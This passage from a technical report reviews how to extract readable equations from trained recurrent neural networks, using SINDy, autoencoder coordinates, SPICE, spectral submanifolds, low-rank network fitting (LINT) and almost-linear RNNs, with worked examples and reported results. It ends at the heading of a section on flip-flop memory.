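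A trained RNN does not have this problem. The analyst knows its equation, and so can compute the velocity at any hidden state to machine precision and pass it to the package, which accepts precomputed derivatives. If the network runs in discrete time, the next state replaces the derivative. Much research on SINDy is therefore not needed here, including *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026), which adds a neural network to separate signal from noise.

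The analyst can also choose where to sample. Brunton and colleagues show how much this matters with a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. Three variables capture the flow approximately:

$$\dot x = \mu x - \omega y + Axz,\qquad \dot y = \omega x + \mu y + Ayz,\qquad \dot z = -k(z - x^2 - y^2).$$

If $k$ is large, $z$ quickly settles to $x^2 + y^2$. From then on, the column for $xz$ equals the sum of the columns for $x^3$ and $xy^2$, so the regression cannot distinguish a quadratic equation from a cubic one. When Brunton and colleagues left out the trajectories that start away from the settled motion, the algorithm returned a cubic equation in $x$ and $y$. When they included those trajectories, it returned the quadratic terms that the physics requires. Experimenters may be unable to collect such data, but anyone with a trained RNN can move its state off the usual path and compute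 the velocity there.

Sampling only a few trajectories causes a related problem. Brunton and colleagues recovered a three-variable linear system correctly from a library of second- or third-order polynomials, but got the wrong equations when they added fourth- and fifth-order terms. Along a trajectory of a decaying linear system, each variable is a combination of exponentials, and products of the variables are combinations of exponentials with other rates, so several high-order terms together can approximate a linear one. Sampling states throughout a region avoids this problem.

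Even with free sampling, choosing the samples takes judgement. In the one-unit example, samples very close to zero would give $\dot x \approx x - 0.667x^3$, the start of the Taylor series, with attractors at ±1.22. Samples spread over the wider range gave attractors at ±2.07. The true attractors are at ±1.92. Both fits use exact velocities and the same library. When the library cannot represent the true function, the fitted equation is a compromise, and errors count most where the samples are densest.

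### Why the equation needs latent variables

The number of monomials up to degree $d$ in $n$ variables is

$$\binom{n+d}{d}.$$

A library of all polynomial terms up to third order, including the constant, has 10 candidate terms for two variables and 176,851 for 100 units. Each unit needs its own set of coefficients, so the full network would have about 17.7 million to fit, whereas the recurrent matrix has only 10,000 entries. The regression also needs many more samples than candidate terms. De Silva and colleagues warn that it becomes increasingly ill-conditioned as the library grows, so that small changes in the data produce large changes in the coefficients. They advise starting with linear terms and adding quadratic and cubic ones only as needed.

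A library of the network's own tanh functions would avoid the explosion, but the regression would then simply return the weight matrix. The equation has to live in a few latent variables, and the usual first choice is principal components. These are the perpendicular directions along which the recorded states vary most. If the columns of $P$ are the leading directions and $\bar x$ is the average state, the latent variables and their rates are

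$$\eta = P^{\mathsf T}(x - \bar x), \qquad \dot\eta = P^{\mathsf T}v(x,u).$$

Brunton and colleagues used this kind of reduction on the cylinder flow, whose simulation has 292,500 values at each moment. The two strongest components capture the regular oscillation. They deliberately added a third direction, known from earlier work on fluids, which connects the unstable steady flow to the average of the oscillation, because a direction can matter to the dynamics even when it ranks low by variance. In an RNN, a state may spend very little time near the saddle that determines its next memory, and the direction in which it leaves may add little to the total variance.

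The formula for $\dot\eta$ is exact, but the rate may not be a function of $\eta$ alone. Two hidden states can have the same first two principal components but differ in the other 98, and the network may move them differently. This happens in the cylinder model when $z$ is dropped. At a given $x$ and $y$, the growth rate is $\mu$ when $z = 0$ and $\mu + A(x^2+y^2)$ once $z$ has settled. The regression data then contain scatter that looks like noise, even though the network is deterministic and the velocities are exact, and more samples will not remove it. An equation in few variables works only if the visited states lie close to a surface on which the latent variables determine the rest. The polynomial models of the SSMLearn package start from this assumption.

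### Learning the coordinates and the equation together

Principal components are linear functions of the hidden state, and they are computed without regard to how the state changes over time. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) replaces principal components with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it to a few variables. An encoder $\varphi$ maps the state $x$ to latent variables $z = \varphi(x)$, and a decoder $\psi$ maps them back. Training fits the autoencoder and the equation $\dot z = f(z)$ together, with $f$ drawn from a library.

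The loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal L = |x-\psi(z)|^2 + \lambda_1\bigl|\dot x - \nabla\psi(z) f(z)\bigr|^2 + \lambda_2\bigl|\nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot x - f(z)\bigr|^2 + \lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1 .$$

The first part measures how well the decoder restores the state. The next two compare the equation with the true motion, once in the original variables and once in the latent ones. The last is a penalty equal to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours small coefficients. The comparison in the original variables is important because the encoder could reduce the latent error just by shrinking $z$, and the decoder could then enlarge it again. Every 500 passes through the data, the training procedure permanently deletes coefficients below 0.1. A final stage keeps the set of surviving terms fixed and trains without the penalty, which would otherwise leave their coefficients too small.

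Champion and colleagues generated 128 measured variables from the three variables of a Lorenz system and their cubes, then trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two found equations with 7 terms, two with 10, one with 11 and five with 15 or more. One of the 7-term equations did not look like the Lorenz system at first, but it took the same form after its variables were rescaled and one was shifted. Its coefficients were then 10.0, 27.7 and 2.7, where the true ones are 10, 28 and 2.67. The 10-term equations had the lowest error, but the team preferred the 7-term equation because both errors were very small and it had the fewest terms. The shorter equation was the true one here, but someone who did not already know the Lorenz equations would have had to choose it for its brevity despite its higher error.

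Their other two examples give mixed support to that trust. On simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten runs found the correct one-term equation, and these had the lowest errors. Another run found a linear oscillator, which is just as short but fits worse. On a chemical spiral wave, nine of ten runs found equations with two terms. Three were linear oscillations and six were nonlinear, with similar errors, so there was no basis in length or accuracy for choosing between them. All the spiral wave data came from one starting condition. With an RNN, the analyst could also start the network at other amplitudes and check whether the frequency stays the same, as it must for a linear oscillator.

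The encoder and decoder are also part of the explanation, because a person could read the equation without them but couldn't relate its variables to the network's units. In the Lorenz example, they have about 21,000 adjustable parameters, while the equation has seven terms. An autoencoder of that size would have about twice as many parameters as the recurrent matrix of a 100-unit network.

In *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, Gao, Williams and Kutz (2025) train a GRU to reconstruct a whole physical field from a few sensors. They caution that SINDy is unlikely to fit the hidden state of such a network if nothing constrained it during training, so they gradually train the network and the equation to match each other. Using this method on a task-trained RNN would have the same drawback as co-training with the JSLDS.

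### How coordinates change the length of an equation

The following worked example shows how far the number of terms depends on the choice of axes. The system

$$\dot x = x - x^3, \qquad \dot y = -y$$

has three terms. It has a saddle at the origin and attractors at $(\pm1, 0)$. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, with $u = (x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $w = (x-y)/\sqrt2$. The same motion obeys

$$\dot u = w - \tfrac14(u+w)^3, \qquad \dot w = u - \tfrac14(u+w)^3 .$$

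Each cube expands into four monomials, $u^3 + 3u^2w + 3uw^2 + w^3$, so the system now has ten terms. Other oblique angles give twelve terms, because each equation then has two linear terms instead of one. The eigenvalues are still 1 and −1 at the origin, and −2 and −1 at both attractors.

Thresholding makes the problem worse. In the original axes, every coefficient has size 1, so a threshold of 0.3 changes nothing. In the rotated axes, the coefficients of $u^3$ and $w^3$ are 0.25, so the same threshold deletes all four of these terms in the first round. The fitted equation is then shorter than the exact one in those axes, but only approximate.

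Principal components don't prevent this, because they depend on the variance of the recorded states. Recording more trials of one kind can rotate them, and the equation can then gain or lose terms even though the network has not changed. If the recorded states vary equally in $x$ and $y$, principal component analysis has no preferred axes.

An autoencoder can find the short version, but it can also go too far. Between the two attractors, define $q = x/\sqrt{1-x^2}$. Differentiating gives

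$$\dot q = \frac{\dot x}{(1-x^2)^{3/2}} = q, \qquad \dot y = -y .$$

This system is linear, has two terms, and is exact for every state with $|x| < 1$. It is shorter than the original equation, but the nonlinearity has moved into the change of coordinates. The system also omits both attractors, because $q$ goes to infinity as $x$ approaches ±1, and the attractors are what an explanation of a memory network needs to explain.

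How much an equation's brevity counts in its favor therefore depends on the coordinates and the library. Brevity is some evidence when the analyst fixes both in advance, since few arbitrary systems would then happen to have a short equation, but it is much weaker evidence when a flexible encoder has searched for coordinates that make the equation short. Champion and colleagues built the autoencoder to deal with this dependence, but their examples, like most tests of SINDy, use systems that have a short equation, and a trained RNN may not have one.

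### SPICE: coordinates built into the network

SPICE (Sparse, Interpretable Cognitive Equations) reduces the coordinate problem by restricting the network before training. Weinhardt, Eckstein, Musslick and colleagues developed it to find equations that describe how people learn from rewards. They presented an early version in *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior* (2024) and a fuller one in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* (2025).

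The data are choices in a two-armed bandit task, where a participant repeatedly picks one of two options and sometimes receives a reward. An RNN learns to model these choices using a memory of only a few variables, such as the current value of each option. Because human choices are noisy, the early version trains an ensemble of networks to reach a stable result. SINDy then fits an equation to how the memory variables change from one trial to the next. The documentation of SPICE (2024) also describes participant embeddings, sets of learned numbers that let the model represent differences between people.

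A standard learning rule shows why a short equation is plausible here. Let $Q$ be the value of the chosen option and $r$ the reward, either 0 or 1. Suppose a person moves $Q$ towards 1 at rate $\alpha_+$ after a reward and towards 0 at rate $\alpha_-$ otherwise. Both cases fit into one equation:

$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_-)\,Q_t + \alpha_+\,r_t - (\alpha_+-\alpha_-)\,r_tQ_t .$$

It has three terms, all from a quadratic library. If the two rates are equal, the last term disappears. People's equations can therefore differ in their terms as well as their coefficients, and SPICE aims to detect both kinds of difference.

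The first tests used simulated agents with known rules. In SPICE's *Weinhardt et al. 2024 Case Study*, 50 agents have separate learning rates for reward and penalty, each drawn between 0.2 and 0.8, along with a forgetting rate and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The developers report that SPICE accurately recovered the structure and parameters of known learning models. The tests show that the pipeline can find a short rule through a trained network, but the agents already followed such a rule. A tutorial, SPICE's *Implementing Weinhardt et al. (2024)*, plots the simulated agent, the trained RNN and the extracted equation on the same session. Comparing the equation with the RNN matters most for explaining the network, since an equation could match the agent well and still misrepresent the RNN.

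On human choices, SPICE found new equations that outperformed existing models. It also found structural differences in participants with depression, including the loss of a nonlinear exploration term that regulates how flexibly people behave. A missing term is a more specific claim than a difference in learning rate, but it may depend on the threshold. In the rule above, a person with rates of 0.50 and 0.45 has an interaction coefficient of −0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would delete that term, making a small difference in degree look like a missing mechanism.

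Other evidence supports the idea that simple linear updating is not enough. In *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette and colleagues (2025) also chose terms from a list of linear and nonlinear functions and arrived at a quadratic learning rule with a bias towards negative outcomes.

SPICE's architecture helps make sparsity possible. The model combines small recurrent modules with equations written by hand, so its variables have roles before training begins. If a fixed choice rule compares the values of the two options, the network cannot rotate those values into arbitrary mixtures without changing its choices. An ordinary RNN has no such restriction, because its readout weights can undo any rotation of the hidden state. SPICE also sets the number of variables in advance, which keeps the library small. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via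 Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) instead obtain simple models by penalizing the excess information that the network carries.

SPICE is the closest established use of SINDy to the one considered here, because it extracts sparse equations from trained RNNs. But its networks learn to imitate choices through a few predefined variables. The flip-flop and integration networks instead learn a task with a hundred or more unrestricted units, so SPICE's success does not show that SINDy would find a short equation in them.

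### Missing library terms

SINDy can only choose from the functions in its library. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, object that the analyst therefore needs considerable prior knowledge of the system, which limits the method's use for discovering anything new. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that SINDy performs poorly when the library cannot represent the dynamics sparsely, but they argue that the failure tends to be visible. Many terms stay active, often with coefficients of very different sizes, and the error is still large.

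The warning does not always appear. In the one-unit example the true function, tanh, was not in the library, yet the fit gave a two-term cubic that explains 91% of the variance in the velocity and has the right number of fixed points. The table compares the cubic's local behaviour with the network's, and includes two fits with larger libraries at the same ten states.

| Equation | Attractors | Rate at 0 | Rate at the attractors |
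|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ±1.92 | 1.00 | −0.83 |
| Terms up to $x^3$ | ±2.07 | 0.54 | −1.07 |
| Terms up to $x^5$ | ±1.90 | 0.82 | −1.02 |
| Terms up to $x^3$, and $\tanh x$ | ±1.92 | 1.00 | −0.83 |

The cubic equation gives half the true rate at which the state leaves the unstable point, while linearization gives the rate exactly. Adding a fifth-order term helps, but its coefficient is only 0.024, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove it. The term also creates two false fixed points at ±3.09, just outside the sampled range, and states beyond these points diverge to infinity. If the library includes tanh, the regression recovers the network's equation exactly.

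The last row is the best reply to the critics. Someone analyzing a trained RNN can look up its nonlinearity, while a biologist or climate scientist might have to guess. Other extensions let a short list of terms express more. *SINDy-PI* (2020) searches for implicit equations, in which the rate of change may appear inside the terms. For instance, the right-hand side of $\dot x = x/(1+x^2)$ has an infinite power series, but the equation's implicit form, $\dot x + x^2\dot x = x$, has only three terms.

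The reply is weaker for a large network. In the latent variables, the recurrent part of the velocity is a weighted sum of one hundred tanh functions, each applied to a different mixture of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. A library with $\tanh\eta_1$ and $\tanh\eta_2$ doesn't contain these functions, and adding them all brings back the original weights in another form. An analyst who knows the nonlinearity of the units therefore still doesn't know which short list of functions suits the latent variables. But the analyst can measure the error at as many new states as needed, and so should soon notice a poor library.

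Brenner and colleagues make a second objection, that a readable equation can still be hard to analyse, as nonlinear differential equations usually are. They prefer models made of linear pieces. The objection is serious for an equation in ten variables, but much less so for one in two, which a person can draw as a map of arrows. A system of two cubic equations in two variables has at most nine isolated fixed points, and standard algebra can find them all. This gives a complete list for the fitted equation, which a numerical search of the full network can't guarantee for the network. The analyst can then search the network near each point on the list to see whether it has a fixed point there too.

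## A middle position: reduced nonlinear models on a low-dimensional surface

A model that describes the whole region a network uses can have many terms. If it has only one or two variables, a person can read its attractors and basins off a plot, so the length of the formula hardly matters. On this view, researchers who use sparse equation discovery are right to look for a global model in a few variables, but they don't need to delete terms.

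Keeping all the terms also avoids sparse regression's sensitivity to the choice of axes. In the earlier example, rotating the axes turned a three-term equation into a ten-term one, but both versions are cubic polynomials. Ordinary least squares with every monomial up to third order therefore finds the same vector field in either set of axes, or in any linear transformation of them. The individual coefficients still depend on the axes and so mean little on their own, which leaves the analyst to interpret the plot instead.

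### Surfaces attached to a fixed point

Marraffa and colleagues build such models on spectral submanifolds (SSMs), which are invariant surfaces attached to a fixed point. A surface is invariant if every trajectory that starts on it stays on it. Many invariant surfaces can touch the same eigenvectors, as a linear example shows:

$$\dot x = -x, \qquad \dot y = -2.5\,y .$$

Every trajectory lies on a curve $y = C|x|^{2.5}$, and all these curves are tangent to the $x$-axis at the origin. The third derivative is infinite there unless $C = 0$, so the $x$-axis is the only smooth curve. It is the SSM of the slow direction. In a nonlinear system, the SSM bends away from the eigenvectors, and the motion on it can also be nonlinear.

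To construct one, the analyst computes the Jacobian at the fixed point and chooses the eigenvectors along which perturbations decay most slowly or grow. A large gap between the real parts of successive eigenvalues is a good cutoff, because perturbations beyond it decay quickly. The chosen eigenvectors span the spectral subspace $E$. For an attracting fixed point, the spectral quotient $\sigma(E)$ is the fastest decay rate outside $E$ divided by the slowest one inside it, rounded down. (The paper's formula swaps the maximum and minimum, but the description beside it is correct.) In the example, $\sigma(E) = 2$. The SSM is the only invariant surface tangent to $E$ that has $\sigma(E)+1$ continuous derivatives.

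The theorem also requires nonresonance. No sum of $m$ eigenvalues from $E$, counting repeats, may equal an eigenvalue outside $E$, for any $m$ from 2 to $\sigma(E)$. Another small system shows why:

$$\dot x = \lambda x, \qquad \dot y = \mu y + c\,x^2 .$$

Suppose the invariant curve is $y = a x^2$. Differentiating it gives $\dot y = 2a\lambda x^2$, and the second equation gives $\dot y = (a\mu + c)x^2$, so

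$$a = \frac{c}{2\lambda - \mu}.$$

If $\mu = 2\lambda$, there is no such $a$. The invariant curves then contain a term in $x^2\ln|x|$, which has no second derivative at the origin. At an unstable fixed point, the general theorem needs a stronger condition involving all the eigenvalues. But if $E$ contains every growing direction and all the others decay, then $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ is negative, so a denominator such as $2\lambda - \mu$ cannot be zero.

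The two-variable system from the start of the report shows what the expansion adds to linearization. Write the curve that leaves the saddle as $x_2 = h(x_1)$. It is invariant if

$$h'(x_1)\,(1-x_1^2)\,h(x_1) = \tfrac12 x_1 - h(x_1).$$

Matching powers of $x_1$ gives $h = 0.366x_1 + 0.054x_1^3 + 0.022x_1^5 + \dots$, and the motion along the curve obeys

$$\dot x_1 = 0.366\,x_1 - 0.312\,x_1^3 - 0.032\,x_1^5 - \dots$$

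The first term is the linearization, which sent $x_1$ to 39. The true attractors are at ±1. Stopping at third order puts them at ±1.08, at fifth order ±1.03, and at seventh order ±1.01. All the coefficients come from derivatives at the saddle, so a local calculation locates two attractors that the linear system there cannot represent.

### Fitting the surface and the motion on it

For a network of 100 units one can do the same expansion from the weights, but Marraffa's team instead fitted the polynomials to simulated trajectories with SSMLearn, an open-source package. Let $y = x - x^*$ be the displacement from the fixed point, and let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning $E$. The latent variables are $\eta = V^{\mathsf T}y$. SSMLearn makes two fits:

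$$y \approx V\eta + H\,\phi_{2:M}(\eta), \qquad \dot\eta \approx W_r\,\phi_{1:K}(\eta).$$

$\phi_{2:M}$ is the list of all monomials from order 2 to $M$, and $\phi_{1:K}$ is the list from order 1 to $K$. The matrix $H$ describes how the surface bends, and $W_r$ describes the motion on it. If the analyst already knows $V$, the first fit has a single best solution. The second fit is the regression that SINDy uses, without the step that deletes terms. Substituting a solution $\eta(t)$ into the first equation gives the activity of all 100 units.

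A constant input can enter the model as an extra variable $\mu$ with $\dot\mu = 0$, so that one polynomial covers a range of inputs. Bounded noise turns the fixed point into a moving trajectory, and the surface moves with it.

The method has to start near a fixed point, so it depends on the same numerical search as fixed-point linearization, and it cannot use a ghost instead. A single fitted model also fails if its fixed point disappears as the input varies, as happened in the context-dependent network. The reduced equation holds only after activity along the fast directions has decayed, so it does not describe the first moments after a pulse.

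### A sine-wave generator in two variables

Their clearest test is a network of 100 tanh units, trained in an earlier study, whose constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave. Like Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, it has an unstable fixed point where one complex pair of eigenvalues has positive real parts and the other eigenvalues have much lower real parts. The SSM is the two-dimensional surface along which trajectories leave the fixed point.

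Marraffa and colleagues used a third-order polynomial for the surface and a sixth-order one for the motion (one passage of the paper says seventh), the lowest orders that gave errors they considered small. The fitted equation has a limit cycle, a closed orbit that attracts nearby trajectories. For a target frequency of 1.9 Hz, the cycle runs at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. Unlike linearization, the nonlinear model also gives the output's amplitude, because the size of the orbit determines it.

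The model has only two variables but many terms. A sixth-order polynomial in two variables has 27 monomials without the constant, so the equation for the motion has 54 coefficients, 27 for each variable. The surface adds seven coefficients for each unit, or 700 in all. Together these are far fewer than the 10,000 recurrent weights, but too many to read one by one.

The average distance between the trajectories and the fitted surface is about 0.02, but the normalized error of the predicted trajectories is about 0.5, compared with about 0.03 for the decision network. The surface therefore fits well, and the error is in the predicted motion along it. Some of this error may be phase drift. Two points on the same circle are half a radius apart when their phases differ by 29 degrees, and a frequency mismatch of 0.01 Hz produces that difference in eight seconds, or 15 cycles. On shorter trajectories,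 the model must also have the wrong orbit shape or the wrong approach to the orbit. The team calls the description complete and detailed, which is too strong for a model with this error. The model gives the kind of attractor and the frequency, but it predicts the network's state at a given moment poorly.

A second model includes the input as a variable and keeps all monomials up to fourth order. Its frequencies agree with those of the full network to within about 0.1 Hz. An error of 0.1 Hz puts the prediction half a cycle out of phase after five seconds, but the model uses one equation for inputs that linearization has to treat one at a time.

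The same steps reduced the decision network to one variable and turned the ring of slow points in an angle-memory network into a closed curve joining fixed points.

### When the latent equation follows from the weights

In a low-rank network, the reduced equation requires no fitting. The rank-one case is easy to derive. Let the recurrent matrix be

$$W = \frac1N\,m\,n^{\mathsf T},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are vectors with one entry per unit. The recurrent input to the units is always a multiple of $m$, and $n$ determines which multiple. Call the columns of the input matrix $I_1, I_2, \dots$ and write the hidden state as

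$$x = \kappa\,m + \sum_s v_s\,I_s .$$

Any other part of the starting state decays with time constant $\tau$, so leave it out. Substituting this into the network's equation and collecting the terms along each vector gives

$$\tau\dot v_s = -v_s + u_s, \qquad \tau\dot\kappa = -\kappa + \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N n_j\tanh\Bigl(m_j\kappa + \sum_s I_{js}v_s\Bigr).$$

The $v_s$ are smoothed copies of the inputs. Once they settle under a constant input, $\kappa$ is the only variable left. This reduction is exact for any number of units. With no input, $\tau = 1$, every $m_j = 1$ and every $n_j = 2$, the equation for $\kappa$ becomes $\dot\kappa = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa$, which is the one-unit example that sparse regression approximated with a cubic.

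With varied weights, the reduced equation is as long as the original equation for a single unit, but its right-hand side depends on only one variable. An analyst can therefore plot it and see every fixed point and basin boundary. A network of rank $R$ has $R$ such variables.

The Jacobian of a rank-one network shows how this account relates to linearization:

$$J = \frac1\tau\Bigl(-I + \frac1N\,m\,(Dn)^{\mathsf T}\Bigr),$$

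where $D$ is again the diagonal matrix of slopes. One mode has right eigenvector $m$, left eigenvector $Dn$ and eigenvalue $\frac1\tau(-1 + \frac1N n^{\mathsf T}Dm)$. All the other modes decay with time constant $\tau$. If $\frac1N n^{\mathsf T}Dm$ is close to 1, the network can hold a graded value along $m$. A small input along $I_s$ moves that value in proportion to $\frac1N n^{\mathsf T}D I_s$. Since $D$ depends on the state, a second input can change how strongly the first one counts, although no weight has changed.

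Other weights would produce the same behaviour. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) shows that in rank-one linear networks, the response to an input depends on only four overlaps among the input vector, the readout vector and the two recurrent vectors. An overlap is the average product of two vectors' corresponding entries. Six other quantities, including the lengths of the four vectors, do not affect the output. Two networks with the same four overlaps but different values for the other six quantities gave identical outputs, even with noise added to the input. They differed only once training began, when one network's loss plateaued and the other's did not. An analyst who fits weights to a network's activity may therefore recover its function but not its actual weights.

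### Fitting a low-rank network to a trained one

Unconstrained training does not produce an exactly low-rank matrix, so the derivation does not apply directly to most networks. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fit a low-rank network to the activity of a trained one. Their method, LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories), adjusts $m$, $n$ and the input vectors by gradient descent to minimize the squared difference between the firing rates of the two networks, summed over units, time steps and trials. Each unit of the fitted network corresponds to one unit of the original. Unlike co-training with the JSLDS, LINT does not change the original network.

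They first tested LINT on low-rank networks of 512 units, so that they could compare the fitted weights with the true ones. In the working-memory task, the network must report the difference between two successive stimuli, and in delayed match-to-sample it must report whether two stimuli separated by a delay are the same. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the activity that the fitted network reproduces.

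| Task | Rank | Correlation of the weights | Correlation of the effective weights | $R^2$ of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Working memory | 2 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The effective weights leave out the part of $n$ that is perpendicular to $m$ and to the input vectors. That part has no effect if the units are linear, and its effect on tanh units vanishes in very large networks with normally distributed weights. The low correlations of the raw weights are therefore unsurprising. The last row is more worrying because it has the best match in activity but the worst match in effective weights.

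Valente and colleagues then fitted low-rank networks to the activity of networks trained without a rank constraint. Rank one was enough to reproduce the activity in context-dependent decisions, and rank two in delayed match-to-sample. Higher ranks helped only marginally. The fitted networks also performed the task when connected to the original readout, although the fit had not used the output. A more obvious method is to keep only the largest components of the trained weight matrix, using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size. For context-dependent decisions, this method required rank four or five, and a much higher rank when the initial random weights were larger, so a component can evidently be large and contribute little to the task.

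The required rank can be higher than two. In the $K$-back task, the network has to report the $K$th most recent of a series of pulses of +1 or −1. For $K$ from 2 to 6, the fit needed a rank of about $K$. The reduced model therefore grows with the number of things the network has to remember, and an analyst can no longer plot it once it has more than two or three variables.

The plot still works for delayed match-to-sample. Without input, the rank-two model has four attractors, four saddles and one repeller at the origin. Because tanh is bounded, the flow in the plane points inwards at large distances, so the number of attractors and repellers minus the number of saddles must be 1. The list passes this check, since $4 + 1 - 4 = 1$. A list that failed would be incomplete, but a list missing one attractor and one saddle would still pass. During a stimulus only two of the four attractors remain,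 which explains how the input moves the network from one memory to another.

The strongest evidence for LINT comes from silencing units. In the rank-one model of a context-dependent network, the team found two groups of units, each with strong weights from a different context cue. A cue drives its group towards the flat part of the tanh curve, where the units respond weakly to the evidence they would otherwise pass on. The model predicted that silencing either group would ruin performance in one context but not the other. Silencing the same units in the original network had that effect, and the pattern of errors also matched. Without one of the groups, the network behaved as if it were always in the same context. The groups were not apparent from the original network's weights.

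This is better evidence than a close fit, because the model was not fitted to networks with missing units. It also guards against the ambiguity that Ger and Barak describe. Two networks with equal overlaps can divide them differently among their units, so removing the same units may affect the two networks differently. But the test removes large groups of units and checks only the final choice, not the speed of the motion or the exact position of a saddle. The fit also covers only states that occur during trials.

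LINT also works with incomplete recordings. On context-dependent decisions, rank-one fits kept most of their accuracy with as few as 1% of the units, while fits without a rank constraint lost accuracy sooner as units were removed. In recordings from the two monkeys of the Mante experiment, a rank-one network explained 66% and 57% of the variance in held-out conditions. It also predicted that most of the neurons were unnecessary for the choice, but nobody had tested this by silencing them in the animals.

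### A few linear regions

The polynomial expansions behind SSMs need smooth dynamics, and a ReLU has a kink at zero. Almost-linear RNNs (AL-RNNs) make use of that kink. Brenner and colleagues introduced them for reconstructing dynamical systems from data. Of the $M$ units in the network, only $P$ apply a ReLU and the rest are linear:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + h .$$

Here $s_t$ is the input, $h$ is a constant, and $\Phi$ replaces negative values of the last $P$ units with zero. The whole network is linear as long as none of these units changes sign. Their signs therefore divide state space into $2^P$ regions, each with its own matrix, and the state moves continuously across the borders. A label of $P$ bits identifies each region and provides the switching rule that a list of Jacobians lacks.

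A small worked example with $M = P = 2$ stores one bit. Write $[z]_+$ for the ReLU:

$$z_1' = 2[z_1]_+ - 2[z_2]_+ - 1, \qquad z_2' = 2[z_1]_+ - 2[z_2]_+ - 3 .$$

The prime means the next time step. Solving one linear system per region gives all the fixed points.

| Signs of $z_1, z_2$ | Solution | Inside its region? | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (3, 1) | yes, attractor | 0, 0 |
| +, − | (1, −1) | yes, saddle | 2, 0 |
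| −, + | (1, −1) | no | 0, −2 |
| −, − | (−1, −3) | yes, attractor | 0, 0 |

The search is complete, unlike a numerical search of a tanh network, but the computation it needs grows quickly. Ten ReLU units give 1,024 regions, and with $P$ units, a search for cycles of length $k$ has to cover up to $2^{kP}$ sequences of regions. In practice, trajectories visit few regions. Brenner's group fitted a model with ten ReLU units to the Rössler system, a standard chaotic example. The model used 45 regions, and four of these held 80% of the data.

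One ReLU unit could not store the bit in this way, however many linear units accompany it. The matrices of the two regions differ only in the ReLU unit's column. By Cramer's rule, that unit's value at a fixed point is therefore a numerator shared by both regions, divided by the determinant of the identity minus the region's matrix. If both fixed points were stable, both determinants would be positive, so the unit would have the same sign at both points and they could not lie in different regions.

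Brenner and colleagues also proved that the sequence of region labels preserves the type of motion. If no region has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 and the state stays bounded, a trajectory approaches a fixed point exactly when its labels end in one label repeated forever, and a cycle exactly when they end in a repeating pattern. The eigenvalue condition excludes perfect integrators, which have an eigenvalue of 1.

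The method did well on systems whose simplest piecewise-linear form was already known. It found two regions for the Rössler system and three for the Lorenz system, the same numbers mathematicians had found, and the graph of transitions between regions stayed the same across training runs. The sparse autoencoder, by contrast, found equations of quite different lengths for the Lorenz system. The smallest models reproduced the organization of the attractors but not their full shape. There is no settled rule for choosing $P$, but the team suggests increasing it until the accuracy levels off.

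### How much nonlinearity a task needs

Because $P$ sets the amount of nonlinearity, we can also use AL-RNNs to measure how much nonlinearity a task requires. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) does this for a range of tasks. Classifying the sentiment of film reviews required none. A linear network did about as well as one with 100 ReLU units, by adding up the evidence along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1.

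On context-dependent integration, by contrast, linear networks stayed at chance, and adding one ReLU unit brought accuracy close to perfect. A linear network cannot solve the task because its output is the sum of one part that depends on the context and another that depends on the evidence. Replacing evidence of (+, −) in the two streams with (−, +) therefore changes the output by the same amount in both contexts, but the task requires the output to fall in one context and rise in the other. With one ReLU unit, the context can move the state into a different region, where a different matrix processes the evidence.

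Brenner and Koppe found the same jump in the addition problem, where the network must sum two marked numbers in a long stream. They proved that a linear AL-RNN can't solve it, and found that adding one ReLU unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude. In a copying task with a delay of 200 steps, linear networks did better than chance, networks with one ReLU unit often had perfect recall, and fully nonlinear networks did worst. On eleven cognitive tasks adapted from Driscoll's multitask study, a linear network solved two, and adding one ReLU unit improved performance on nearly all of them at once.

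More demanding tasks need more nonlinear units. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into sequences of actions. The encoder and decoder had 128 units each. Fully linear networks got 20 to 30% of the sequences right. Up to four ReLU units in each part were not enough to solve the task, but with 32 in each, accuracy exceeded 99.9%. The nonlinearity mattered mostly in the decoder. Networks with a linear encoder could reach 99%, but those with a linear decoder stayed below 80%.

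These numbers depend on how training went as well as on what the task requires. A fully nonlinear network can behave like an almost-linear one if its units stay away from zero, so its poor results on copying must come from training. Consistent with this, its loss curves were very irregular. The best number of ReLU units also depends on the amount of data. With 20 examples per task in the multitask suite, networks with one to eight ReLU units did best, but with 500 the fully nonlinear ones did. A network with few ReLU units can still have many parameters, because every region has an $M \times M$ matrix.

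On the addition problem, networks with tanh units instead of ReLUs had about ten times the error, because tanh has no sharp border between linear regimes. The small number of regions may therefore be specific to ReLU networks. To find out, an analyst could fit an AL-RNN to the trajectories of a tanh network trained on the same task, as Brenner's group did with heartbeat recordings, and then run the kind of inactivation test that LINT passed.

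## Flip-flop memory: whether the attractors are enough

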